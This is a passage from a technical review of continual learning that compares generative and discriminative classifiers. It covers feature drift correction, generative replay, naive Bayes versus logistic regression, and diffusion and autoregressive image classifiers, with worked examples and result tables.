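Yoneda and colleagues attribute SLDA's lower accuracy partly to its shared covariance matrix, since every new motion changes the matrix and can move the boundaries between old ones. For example, suppose two classes, A and B, have means (0, 0) and (4, 0), each with the identity matrix as covariance. The boundary between them is the vertical line x₁ = 2, and 97.7% of the inputs from each class fall on the correct side. If an equally frequent class C is added whose two features have variance 3 and covariance 2, the shared matrix then has variances of 5/3 and a covariance of 2/3. This tilts the boundary between A and B to x₁ = 2 + 0.4x₂, and only 96.8% of their inputs fall on the correct side, even when A and B are the only allowed answers.

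This loss comes from LDA's assumption that all classes have the same covariance, which is false for C. It isn't forgetting, because LDA trained jointly on A, B and C would have the same tilted boundary. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated updates accumulate as motions are added, but with exact sums the final matrix doesn't depend on the number of updates. SMCM avoids the assumption by keeping separate matrices, but it also replaces the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution. The study doesn't test a Gaussian classifier with separate matrices, so its results don't show how much of the 14.6-point difference on 16 motions comes from each change.

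## What density models forget when classes share a network

A classifier with separate class models or fixed features retains its old classes because later training never changes the parameters that describe them. This doesn't establish whether density modelling itself offers any protection against forgetting. Testing that requires all the classes to share a network that keeps learning.

### Reasons to expect more or less forgetting

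In their review, van de Ven and colleagues give a reason to expect forgetting with any loss. Training on a new task probably moves the parameters away from the values that were best for earlier tasks. The amount of forgetting depends on how much the best values differ between tasks.

Discriminative tasks conflict strongly because, while a network learns a third class, the correct score for the first class is low on every training input. A network that learns to reproduce its input has no such conflict. The correct output for a picture of a shoe is that same picture in every task, so copying the input would solve them all. Features that help reproduce new images, such as edges and strokes, also help with old ones.

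A model trained by maximum likelihood is more prone to forgetting than one trained to copy its inputs, because a density must integrate to one. If a model of p(x) trains only on new data, it must remove as much probability elsewhere as it adds around that data. Suppose a Gaussian with variance 1 first learns class A, with mean 0, and then trains only on class B, with mean 4. Its mean moves to 4, and the average log-density of A's inputs falls by 8.

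Class-conditional densities don't compete in this way, since raising p(x|C) doesn't require lowering p(x|A), but they can still interfere through shared parameters. Suppose the mean of each class k is s + c_k, where s is shared and c_k is specific to the class. After learning A and B, the model has s = 0, c_A = 0 and c_B = 4. It then learns a class C with mean 8, starting from c_C = 0. The log-likelihood has the same derivative with respect to s and c_C, so gradient descent moves both to 4. The mean of C is now correct, but the mean of A has moved to 4 and that of B to 8. As a result, the classifier assigns nearly all of B's inputs to A and can't tell whether C's inputs belong to B or C. If the learner freezes s, as Yogatama and colleagues froze their shared language model, only c_C changes, and the means of A and B stay correct.

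### Features learned by reconstruction

Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski (2021), in *On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting*, split each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothes) and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. On each sequence of tasks, they trained a classifier and two networks that reconstruct their input, an autoencoder and a VAE, without any protection against forgetting. The three networks had the same fully connected hidden layers and differed only in the output layer and the loss.

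During each task, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features in the network's last hidden layer to separate that task's two classes. They froze this classifier when the task ended and kept testing it while the network learned later tasks, so any drop in its accuracy came from changes in the features.

The discriminative network's accuracy on a task dropped abruptly when the next task began, then sank towards the 50% expected from guessing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with the autoencoder and the VAE stayed almost level and averaged over 90%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the autoencoder's features fell considerably, though more steadily than with the discriminative ones, and it fell least with the VAE's features.

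A second test compared the features of the same images before and after later training, using an index called centered kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y contain the two sets of features, with one image per row and each feature centred on zero, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical features give 1. By this index, too, the discriminative features changed abruptly and the autoencoder's changed slowly.

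The two tests sometimes give different results. On MNIST, the VAE's features changed a lot during the first two tasks, yet the frozen classifiers kept working. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's features barely changed as measured by CKA, yet the frozen classifiers lost accuracy. One possible reason is that rotating the features doesn't change CKA. If two features swap places, CKA stays at 1, but a frozen classifier then applies its weights to the wrong features. The frozen classifiers are the more relevant test for a learner that stores anything about old classes in terms of the features.

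Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the robustness to more general features. To check this, they trained each network on the first task alone and then fitted new linear classifiers to its features, either one for each of the five tasks or one for all ten classes.

| Network trained on first task only | MNIST, pairs | Fashion-MNIST, pairs | CIFAR-10, pairs | MNIST, all ten | Fashion-MNIST, all ten | CIFAR-10, all ten |
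|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 76.8% | 74.3% | 69.2% | 31.4% | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Autoencoder | 96.8% | 92.1% | 80.5% | 82.9% | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| VAE | 88.9% | 94.2% | 78.9% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 37.4% |

The autoencoder's features are clearly more useful for new classes than the classifier's. But the comparison has no raw-pixel baseline, and a linear classifier can recognise roughly 90% of MNIST digits from raw pixels. The autoencoder's 82.9% is lower, so its features may be more useful only because they retain more of the image than those of a network trained to separate two digits.

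Masarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders are not strictly generative models. An autoencoder trained on squared error assigns no density to its inputs, and it may learn to reconstruct every input well. In their experiment, the reconstruction error on tasks the network hadn't yet seen fell along with the error on the first task, and on CIFAR-10 it fell just as far. This generality helps shared features last, but it would be a fault in a classifier like that of Mao and colleagues, which picks the class with the smallest reconstruction error. The experiment also never classified images by class-conditional likelihood. It used discriminative linear classifiers, which were given the task identity of each image.

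### What makes reconstruction robust

The study by Masarczyk and colleagues builds on *The Surprising Positive Knowledge Transfer in Continual 3D Object Shape Reconstruction* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2021), which trained networks to predict an object's three-dimensional shape from a single view. The networks learned 55 classes of object, such as chairs and bowls, five classes at a time. With ordinary gradient descent and no stored examples, accuracy on the classes seen so far stayed level or rose slightly. The classes differed enough for forgetting to be possible, since in three classes that Thai and colleagues followed, reconstruction was poor until the class arrived, then improved sharply and remained good. An image autoencoder that learned CIFAR-100 one class at a time also ended up as good as one trained on all the classes together.

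Predicting a shape from an image means learning p(shape|image), which doesn't involve a density of the images, so density modelling can't explain why these networks forget so little. Thai and colleagues suggest that a learner forgets less when the distribution of correct outputs changes less from one step to the next. They measured this change for four kinds of output, with 13 classes arriving one at a time. Backward transfer is on a scale where perfect performance is 1.

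| Output predicted from an image | Change in outputs between classes | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.075 | −0.003 |
| 3D shape, seen from the camera | 0.076 | −0.123 |
| Depth of each pixel | 0.084 | −0.136 |
| 3D shape, in a standard pose | 0.105 | −0.220 |

The ranking fits their hypothesis, but it covers only four kinds of output, and the first two differ greatly in backward transfer although they change by almost the same amount. The results also qualify the claim that reconstruction does not suffer from catastrophic forgetting. A value of −0.22 is a substantial drop, though mild compared with the near-total loss in sequential classification.

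### Generators trained in sequence

Shared generative models look much less robust when tested on what they can still generate. In *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning*, Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2018) trained VAEs and generative adversarial networks (GANs) on ten tasks of one class each. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and it produces samples but gives no density. Lesort and colleagues tested a plain version of each model and a conditional one, which also receives the class label as input.

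They then trained a new classifier on images from each generator and measured its accuracy on real images. If a generator can produce only the last class, the classifier's accuracy should be about 10%. These are the results for MNIST.

| How the generator learned | VAE | Conditional VAE | GAN | Conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no remedy | 39.0% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 11.9% |
| EWC | 34.9% | 13.4% | 20.3% | 11.5% |
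| Replay of ten real images per class | 93.0% | 86.5% | 82.7% | 66.1% |
| Replay of its own images | 79.4% | 85.0% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Separate generator for each class | 97.8% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Joint training | 96.9% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 96.7% |

Without a remedy for forgetting, the generators ended up producing only the last digit. The plain VAE's 39.0% overstates what it retained. Plain models don't label their images, so a network trained on all ten digits labeled them, and it gave varied labels to blurry images.

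EWC failed here because the label input never changes when a task has only one class, so EWC can't estimate which weights make the output depend on the label. EWC prevented catastrophic forgetting when Lesort and colleagues gave the conditional GAN two digits per task. When they started with two digits and then added one at a time, it protected the first two but not the later ones.

These results are compatible with the robust features that Masarczyk and colleagues found. A VAE reconstructs an image from hidden numbers that its encoder computes from that image, but it generates new images from randomly drawn numbers. After training on nines, it may still reconstruct a three, even though almost every random draw now produces a nine. Neither study measured the likelihood of old images, and samples are an imperfect guide to it. For example, van de Ven and colleagues' CIFAR-10 VAEs classified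 images fairly accurately but generated poor ones. Still, if a conditional model generates a nine when given the label "three", its estimate of p(x|three) has clearly become much worse.

Replay prevents most of the forgetting on MNIST, but each new generator trains partly on flawed images from the previous one. On CIFAR-10, Lesort and colleagues' generator at first produced recognisable aeroplanes, but small errors accumulated over the ten tasks until the images were blurry and the classes indistinguishable.

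Errors can build up even when there is nothing new to learn. Dzemidovich and Gepperth (2022), in *An empirical comparison of generators in replay-based continual learning*, trained a VAE and a discriminative classifier on all ten digits and then presented the digit 1 again as if it were a new task. The classifier's accuracy on the ten digits was 94.6% after one repetition, 85.6% after two and 80.8% after three. These figures reflect errors in the classifier as well as in the VAE.

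All of these generators are small by current standards. Chen, Inouye and Gao tested diffusion and autoregressive classifiers with a separate model for each task, so their results don't show how much a shared model of either kind would forget.

### A mixture that replays its own samples

A mixture of Gaussians should forget more selectively than a neural network, because each Gaussian covers only a small part of the input space. The density is

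p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

where π_k is the weight of component k. The responsibility γ_k is the share of p(x) that comes from component k, and the derivative of log p(x) with respect to μ_k is γ_k Σ_k⁻¹(x − μ_k). A component with almost no responsibility for the new data therefore hardly moves.

Suppose a mixture has two equally weighted components with variance 1, centred at 0 and 4, and all the new data lies near 8. For an input at 8, the component at 0 has a responsibility of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so it stays where it is. The component at 4 has nearly all the responsibility and moves to 8. The mixture loses the class nearest to the new one and keeps the other's position, although training also shrinks the weight of any component that no longer explains data.

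*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay* (Pfülb and Gepperth, 2021) combines a mixture of this kind with replay. Up to 100 Gaussians model the images of all classes together, and a linear classifier turns the responsibilities into a label, so a density model supplies the features for a discriminative decision. When a new task begins, the mixture generates images of the old classes, and both the mixture and the classifier train on these together with the new images. To generate an image of a particular class, the method approximately inverts the linear classifier to find which components belong to that class, picks one at random and samples from it.

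*Continual Learning with Fully Probabilistic Models* (Pfülb, Gepperth and Bagus, 2021), a companion paper, adds a comparison with a discriminative classifier trained on images from a GAN. Both papers give each method's drop in accuracy from joint training, and the table below shows these drops converted to accuracies on MNIST.

| Method | All digits together | Two tasks of five digits | Five tasks of two digits |
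|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture replay | 87.4% | 86.8% | 77.9% |
| EWC | 97.6% | 62.3% | 25.4% |
| GAN replay | 99.3% | 89.3% | 57.9% |

The mixture loses the least accuracy, but it also starts with the lowest accuracy. GAN replay is still more accurate with two tasks, while the mixture is well ahead with five. However, the GAN replay in this comparison is unusually weak, since generative replay reached 91.3% on the same five tasks in van de Ven and colleagues' experiments. The mixture also needs far fewer numbers by Pfülb and colleagues' count, about 200,000 for inputs with 1,000 dimensions, compared with 3.8 million for GAN replay.

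When the digits arrived one at a time, the mixture's accuracy fell to 64.1% for one order and 71.1% for another. Separate class models would give the same result in either order. Pfülb and colleagues say mixture models have "a benign forgetting behavior", and the calculation with two components partly supports this. But neither paper tests the mixture without replay, so the experiments don't show how much of the protection against forgetting comes from the density model.

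### Stored Gaussians and moving features

A learner can also store a Gaussian for each class and let only the feature extractor keep learning. The Gaussians go out of date as the features change, a problem called feature drift. Without the old images, the learner can't directly recompute their means and covariances.

Suppose the features of class B have mean 4 and variance 1. The network then trains on a new class C, which changes every feature z to 2z + 1, so B's features now have mean 9 and variance 4. Let C's features after this change have mean 15 and variance 4. When choosing between B and C, a classifier that still uses the old Gaussian for B recognises only 27% of B's inputs and assigns the rest to C, so the outdated Gaussian favours the newest class. Updating the stored mean to 9 raises B's accuracy to 87%, and correcting the variance as well raises it to 93%.

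The usual repair is to pass each new image through both the old extractor and the new one, which gives a pair of features, z_old and z_new. After training, the learner fits a map A, called an adapter, that minimises ‖A(z_old) − z_new‖² over these pairs, and applies it to the stored means. In the example, images of class C are enough to find A(z) = 2z + 1, which also moves the means of classes A and B correctly. In a real network, the drift may vary across the feature space, and the new images give little information about the drift in parts that only old classes occupy.

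In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) showed that the learner should adapt the covariances too. They also found that the features tend to collapse into fewer dimensions during training, which biases the classifier towards recent tasks. Their method, AdaGauss, adds a loss that keeps the features spread out.

Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, extend AdaGauss by learning the adapter while the network trains. They keep a frozen copy of the old extractor and add a second map, D, from new features to old ones. Besides the cross-entropy on the new classes, training minimises

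‖D(z_new) − z_old‖² + ‖A(z_old) − z_new‖²

The first term changes both D and the extractor and encourages the new features to retain enough information to recover the old ones. The second term changes only A, which adjusts as the features shift. According to Xu and Krawczyk, accuracy would drop sharply if the second term could also change the extractor.

Another loss trains the two maps to undo each other, so that A(D(z_new)) is close to z_new and D(A(z_old)) is close to z_old. This discourages A from collapsing some directions of the feature space. After the main training, the method briefly fine-tunes A and uses it to move the stored Gaussians. If A is a matrix, a mean μ becomes Aμ and a covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The learner then fits new Gaussians to the new classes and classifies with Bayes' rule.

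Xu and Krawczyk compared the method, BiCyc, with others that store no images. The table shows accuracy after all ten tasks. The network started from random weights on the first three datasets and from weights pretrained on ImageNet on the bird dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCAM (frozen features) | 32.4% | 30.9% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
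| SDC (moves means only) | 40.6% | 29.5% | 35.4% | 50.3% |
| AdaGauss (moves means and covariances) | 46.8% | 32.9% | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| DPCR (ridge regression on corrected statistics) | 50.2% | 34.3% | 49.9% | – |
| BiCyc | 50.6% | 35.4% | 52.7% | 53.7% |

FeCAM's features don't drift, but here they come from only a tenth of the classes, compared with half in Goswami and colleagues' main tests. Continuing to train the features is therefore worthwhile when the first task is small, provided the learner corrects the stored statistics. Accuracy on old CIFAR-100 tasks fell by an average of 34.8 points for SDC, 16.7 for AdaGauss and 13.5 for BiCyc, partly because there were more classes to choose from as tasks were added.

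DPCR is discriminative, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 differs from BiCyc's by no more than the variation between runs. Correcting for drift therefore doesn't require a density model either.

On CIFAR-100, learning the maps in both directions raised AdaGauss's accuracy from 46.8% to 49.4%, while requiring only that the maps undo each other raised it to 47.8%. The smaller gain is plausible because two maps can undo each other and still both be wrong. For example, if A and D leave every feature unchanged, the stored Gaussians don't move. The form of the adapter mattered more. Replacing the small neural networks used for both maps in the main experiments with linear maps lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with ten tasks and 4.2 with twenty. Xu and Krawczyk take this as a sign that the drift varies across the feature space, but the linear maps also had far fewer parameters, which may explain some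 of the drop.

Pretraining reduces the need to correct for feature drift. On the bird dataset, BiCyc was 0.8 points better than AdaGauss with ten tasks and 1.3 points worse with twenty. Xu and Krawczyk explain that pretrained networks usually learn new tasks at a very low learning rate, so their features drift little.

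## Why generative classifiers usually classify less accurately

A generative classifier can keep everything it has learned and still be less accurate than a discriminative network trained on all the classes at once. Van de Ven and colleagues' separate VAEs forgot nothing on CIFAR-10 but scored 26 points below joint training. Such gaps have two main causes. The density model is usually partly wrong, and its errors can change which class scores highest. Maximum likelihood training also mostly favors modeling details of the input that have little to do with its class. The gap can vanish or reverse when there is little data, when the density model is correct, or when the training data contains misleading shortcuts.

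### Counting the same evidence twice

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier that treats the features of an input as independent within each class:

p(x|y) = p(x_1|y) × p(x_2|y) × … × p(x_n|y)

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally frequent, and each input has two yes-or-no features that are independent within each class. Feature u is "yes" for 80% of B's inputs and 20% of A's, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of B by 4 and a "no" divides them by 4. Feature v is "yes" for 90% of B's inputs and 10% of A's, so it changes the odds by a factor of 9. When the features disagree, v outweighs u, so naive Bayes always follows v and is right 90% of the time, the best any classifier can do here.

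Now suppose the data contains u twice, perhaps because two columns record the same measurement. Naive Bayes treats the copy as new evidence, so u changes the odds by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16 and outweighs v. The classifier then always predicts the class that u indicates, and its accuracy drops to 80%. More data doesn't help, because every probability it estimates is already correct and only the assumption of independence is wrong.

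Logistic regression does not have this problem. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, the correct log-odds are 1.4u + 2.2v, where 1.4 and 2.2 are the logarithms of 4 and 9. If u appears twice, logistic regression can give the two copies any weights that add up to 1.4, and its accuracy stays at 90%. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) describes naive Bayes as a logistic regression whose inputs are the log-ratios log [p(x_i|B) / p(x_i|A)] and whose weights are all fixed at one. In the example, suitable weights would be one half for each copy of u and one for v.

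Exact copies are rare, but correlated features cause a milder version of the same error. This may be one reason the Gaussian with independent features did so badly in Mao and colleagues' comparison of class models. LDA can discount correlated features because its covariance matrix measures how they vary together.

### Lower error in the limit, faster learning at the start

Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression in cases where both have linear boundaries. They proved that, as the training set grows, the error of logistic regression approaches the lowest error any linear classifier can reach, assuming that training directly minimises the number of mistakes. Naive Bayes also converges to a linear classifier, so its error in the limit cannot be lower and is often higher.

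However, naive Bayes can approach its own limit with far fewer examples. With n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n in the worst case, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n, because it estimates each p(x_i|y) separately, by counting. With m examples of a class, the chance that one such estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). Two classes have 2n of these probabilities, so the chance that at least one estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most 4n exp(−2ε²m). A modest increase in m therefore makes up for a large increase in n. To be 95% sure that every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, 450 examples per class are enough for 100 features, and 680 are enough for 10,000.

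Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate decisions, because the classifier adds up n log-ratios and their errors can add up too. Ng and Jordan's result therefore also requires that the total log-odds are rarely close to zero relative to n. This holds, for example, if the features are independent within each class and a fixed share of them differs between the classes. The argument gives no guarantee if only five of 10,000 features carry any information about the class.

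Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 standard datasets, averaging results over 1,000 random training-test splits of each. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression usually caught up with or overtook it as the number grew. In some cases logistic regression never caught up, which Ng and Jordan attributed mainly to datasets too small to show how the classifiers compare when training data is plentiful.

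Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated Ng and Jordan's experiments and added LDA with a full covariance matrix. On the eight datasets with continuous features, Gaussian naive Bayes behaved much as it had in the original experiments. But full LDA did better than logistic regression with small training sets and about as well with large ones. The higher final error in these experiments therefore seems to come from the independence assumption, not from generative training itself. Xue and Titterington conclude that the pattern may not extend to all generative and discriminative classifiers. They argue that the choice depends on whether one is more confident in the model of p(x,y) or that of p(y|x).

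They also question the pairing because naive Bayes doesn't always have a linear boundary. If a feature's variance differs between classes, the boundary curves, and naive Bayes may then beat every linear classifier. This may have happened in Terner and colleagues' simulations, which gave two classes different covariance matrices. As the data became closer to Gaussian, naive Bayes appeared to settle at a lower error than logistic regression.

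A correct density model removes the disadvantage. Ng and Jordan note that the statistician Bradley Efron found in 1975 that when the classes really are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, logistic regression needs about one and a half to two times as many examples as LDA for the same result. They reply that this finding has little bearing on cases where the model is wrong. They add that a full covariance matrix estimated from fewer than about n examples, where n is the number of features, has no inverse, so LDA cannot learn from as few examples as naive Bayes. But LDA can do well even when the model isn't exactly right. In Xue and Titterington's datasets, statistical tests rejected the Gaussian assumption for most features, yet LDA still roughly matched logistic regression on large samples.

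*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to more than two classes and to logistic regression trained with its usual loss. For a fixed number of classes, the number of training examples needed again grows with log n for naive Bayes and with n for logistic regression, where n is the number of features. The analysis assumes, among other things, that a fixed share of the features differs between every two classes. Its bound on the extra error of naive Bayes is proportional to the number of pairs of classes, which is 45 for ten classes and 4,950 for a hundred. The guarantee therefore weakens as a continual learner adds classes, although actual errors may grow much more slowly than the bound.

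Zheng and colleagues tested naive Bayes and logistic regression on frozen features from several pretrained vision networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every setting, naive Bayes needed fewer examples to approach its final accuracy. With networks pretrained on labelled images, it was also more accurate than logistic regression at first, but logistic regression later overtook it. The early lead is relevant to continual learners that build on frozen features and receive only a few examples of each new class.

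### How little a label is worth to a density model

The generative objective, log p(x,y), is the sum of log p(y|x) and log p(x). Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that these two terms differ greatly in size. Likelihoods can be measured in bits, since −log₂ p is the length of the code that an ideal compression program would use. A model that gives ten classes equal probability for every image needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to encode the label, so perfect classification can save at most 3.3 bits per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so at 3 bits each, the image itself takes about 9,200 bits.

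If the model improves its predictions by 0.01 bits per colour value, its loss falls by 31 bits per image, more than nine times as much as perfect classification could reduce it. A model of limited flexibility therefore gains more from modelling textures and backgrounds accurately than from distinguishing the classes. Ignoring the class adds only 3.3 bits to the loss, while being confidently wrong can add any number of bits.

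Fetaya and colleagues tested this with a normalizing flow, a neural network built from invertible steps so that it can compute densities exactly. The flow turned each image into a list of hidden numbers, and each class had its own Gaussian over those numbers. With ordinary likelihood training, the classifier reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the separate VAEs. When they added a label term with 3,072 times the weight of the density term, accuracy rose to 83.2%, but the density worsened from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per colour value. That increase is about 215 bits per image, 65 times the largest reduction that better label prediction could bring, so likelihood training alone would never lead to this result.

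The effect was smaller on MNIST, where the extra weight raised accuracy from 96.9% to 99.0%. Knowing the digit makes most of its pixels easy to predict, whereas knowing that a photograph shows a cat leaves open the cat's position, its pose and the background. To separate the difficulty of modelling images from the difficulty of classifying them, Fetaya and colleagues placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The loss rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per pixel, while accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. Density modelling can therefore become much harder while classification stays easy. However, all of these models used the extra label weight, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately a model trained on likelihood alone would classify such images.

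The classifier uses only the differences between the classes' log-likelihoods, which are small compared with the log-likelihoods themselves. If the log-likelihood of one class is 20 bits higher than that of each of nine other classes, that class is 99.999% probable, but 20 bits is only about 0.2% of the bits needed to encode a CIFAR-10 image. An error of that size in modelling the background can determine the label if it doesn't cancel out between classes. Separate class models may be especially prone to this, since each makes its own errors in modelling backgrounds.

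Chen, Inouye and Gao describe a related problem in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*. They added a little noise to an image before their autoregressive model converted it into tokens. The image looked almost the same, but 69% of its tokens changed, and so did its estimated likelihood. Combining the likelihoods of ten noisy versions raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 83.3% to 88.3%. Fine-tuning with a loss that contrasts right and wrong labels raised it to 88.7% without the noisy versions, and using both methods raised it to 89.7%.

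### The gap on photographs

Generative classifiers for photographs have improved quickly. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero Shot Classifier* (2023) introduced a method that chooses the label with the lowest noise-prediction error, and reported that diffusion models trained on ImageNet approached the accuracy of the best discriminative classifiers. Chen, Inouye and Gao later compared several kinds of classifier on the same 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives each classifier's accuracy and the number of arithmetic operations it needs to classify one image.

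| Classifier | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (discriminative) | 94.2% | 16.9 |
| Normalizing flow | 51.1% | 9.2 |
| Diffusion, 25 noisy copies per class | 86.3% | 286,288 |
| Diffusion, in two stages | 90.3% | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive, plain | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| Autoregressive, with all improvements | 89.3% | 4,649 |

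The best generative classifier is 1.6 points less accurate than ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 3.9 points less accurate than ViT-B/16, a transformer. The test contained 5,000 images, so the one-point difference between the diffusion and autoregressive classifiers could be partly due to chance, but the best generative classifier's gap to ViT-B/16 is too large to be explained by chance.

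The difference in computation is far greater. The two-stage diffusion classifier needs about 100,000 times as many operations as ResNet-50, and the improved autoregressive classifier needs about 1,100 times as many. Both run again for every candidate class. The two-stage diffusion classifier also uses 25 noisy copies of the image to find the five most likely classes, then 250 to choose among them.

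The autoregressive model saves compute by eliminating classes early. It represents an image as a series of token maps, from coarse to fine. The first five maps contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, but these are often enough to distinguish a fish from a hen. The classifier uses the first six maps to reduce the 100 classes to ten, then uses the full likelihood to reduce these to three, and applies the noisy averaging only to the last three. The flow needs little compute because a single pass gives the distances to all the class Gaussians, but it is much less accurate.

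Newer generative classifiers nearly match discriminative ones in accuracy. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) attribute the weakness of earlier autoregressive classifiers to their fixed token order, which in many models runs row by row, like text. They instead used a model that can predict tokens in any order, and averaged its log-likelihoods over 20 random orders. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size and 82.7% for DINOv2, a discriminative method that learns its features without labels and then trains a linear classifier on them. They tested on 2,000 images, too few to be sure that the 1.4-point difference from DINOv2 is real.

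In a smaller version, the any-order model had to average over orders to beat a model trained only on row-by-row order. The row-by-row model scored 70.1%, while the any-order model scored 67.0% with one random order, 72.6% with two and 76.9% with twenty. The any-order model does worse with one order because it has to learn many orders with the same number of parameters.

A better estimate of the likelihood did not improve classification. By the rules of probability, the classifier should average the likelihoods over the orders and then take the logarithm. The large model's accuracy was 76.0% with this method, but 81.3% when the classifier averaged the logarithms. Sudakov and colleagues suspect that this is because training maximises the average logarithm. Another likely reason is that one order can dominate an average of likelihoods. Suppose one order gives log-likelihoods of −1,000 for "cat"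 and −999 for "dog", and another gives −1,020 and −1,040. The second order strongly favours "cat", but its likelihoods are so small that they hardly affect the average, and the classifier chooses "dog". If it averages the logarithms instead, "cat" scores 9.5 higher than "dog".

A larger image generator does not always make a better classifier. When Sudakov and colleagues moved to the larger size, their own method's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.3%, but the accuracy of two other autoregressive classifiers fell, from 65.6% to 63.0% and from 64.0% to 55.9%. In Chen, Inouye and Gao's comparison, a classifier based on MeanFlow, which generates images in very few steps, scored only 50.3%.

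These image models learned all the classes together in a shared network, so the nearly closed gap doesn't carry over directly to continual learning.

### The gap on text

Yogatama and colleagues found that their generative LSTMs were more accurate than discriminative ones when trained on few examples, and less accurate when trained on many. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with transformers on nine datasets, including film reviews, news and tweets. They trained every model from scratch, in three sizes, on between 128 examples and the full dataset. The discriminative classifier was an encoder, which reads the whole text and outputs label probabilities. The main generative classifier was an autoregressive language model that receives the label first and then predicts the text.

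The results depended on the size of the network. With one layer, all the methods had close to chance accuracy on small samples, and only the encoder improved as the data grew. With twelve layers, the autoregressive model was more accurate than the encoder on small samples, but its advantage shrank as the data grew, and the encoder was more accurate on the full datasets. This fits the idea that modelling the text as well as the label takes extra capacity.

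Kasa and colleagues report good results for two other methods that they count as generative or "pseudo-generative". A masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words, was the best twelve-layer method on large samples, and a text diffusion model was the best six-layer method on small ones. Both methods classify by hiding the label and predicting it from the text, so they use p(y|x) directly. Their success suggests that learning to predict the text can help a classifier, but it isn't evidence that comparing class-conditional likelihoods is more accurate.

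The same distinction appears within autoregressive models, depending on where the label is placed. Putting the label after the text, so that the model predicts it directly, generally gave worse results than putting it before the text on small samples and better results on large ones. Kasa and colleagues recommend generative models for continual learning with frequent updates and few examples, though they did not test learning in sequence.

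With twelve layers and full training data, the encoder's score fell by 10% when about 51% of the words were missing. The autoregressive model's score fell by the same amount when 38% were missing.

### When shortcuts mislead the discriminative classifier

The best evidence that generative classifiers have an advantage on larger datasets comes from Li and colleagues, who studied shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany a label in the training data but are not reliable signs of it. In one of their datasets, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Few of the men are blond, so a classifier can do well on average by treating "man" as evidence against blond hair, but fail on blond men.

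Li and colleagues used five standard datasets. For three, they measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest, such as blond men. For Camelyon, a set of tissue images, the test images came from a hospital absent from the training data. For FMoW, a set of satellite images, they measured accuracy on images from a later period, in the region where it was lowest. The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text. The discriminative classifiers were ordinary networks and networks trained with three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. They trained all models from random weights and chose the settings without using any information about the shift. The table compares the generative classifier with the best discriminative result in each column.

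| Data | Familiar data, discriminative | Familiar data, generative | Worst group or shifted data, discriminative | Worst group or shifted data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

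The generative classifier did better on every shift, though by only half a point on CelebA. Training from scratch makes the comparison fairer, but in practice discriminative networks usually start from pretrained weights, which could change the results on small datasets.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that once a shortcut lets a discriminative network label most examples correctly and confidently, the derivatives of its loss, p_k − 1[y = k], are close to zero, so those examples barely change the network. A generative model can still learn from them by improving its prediction of the rest of the input. They measured the gradients on CivilComments and found that the discriminative network's gradient on the majority of examples quickly vanished, while the generative model's did not. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a large gradient could also come from details unrelated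 to the class.

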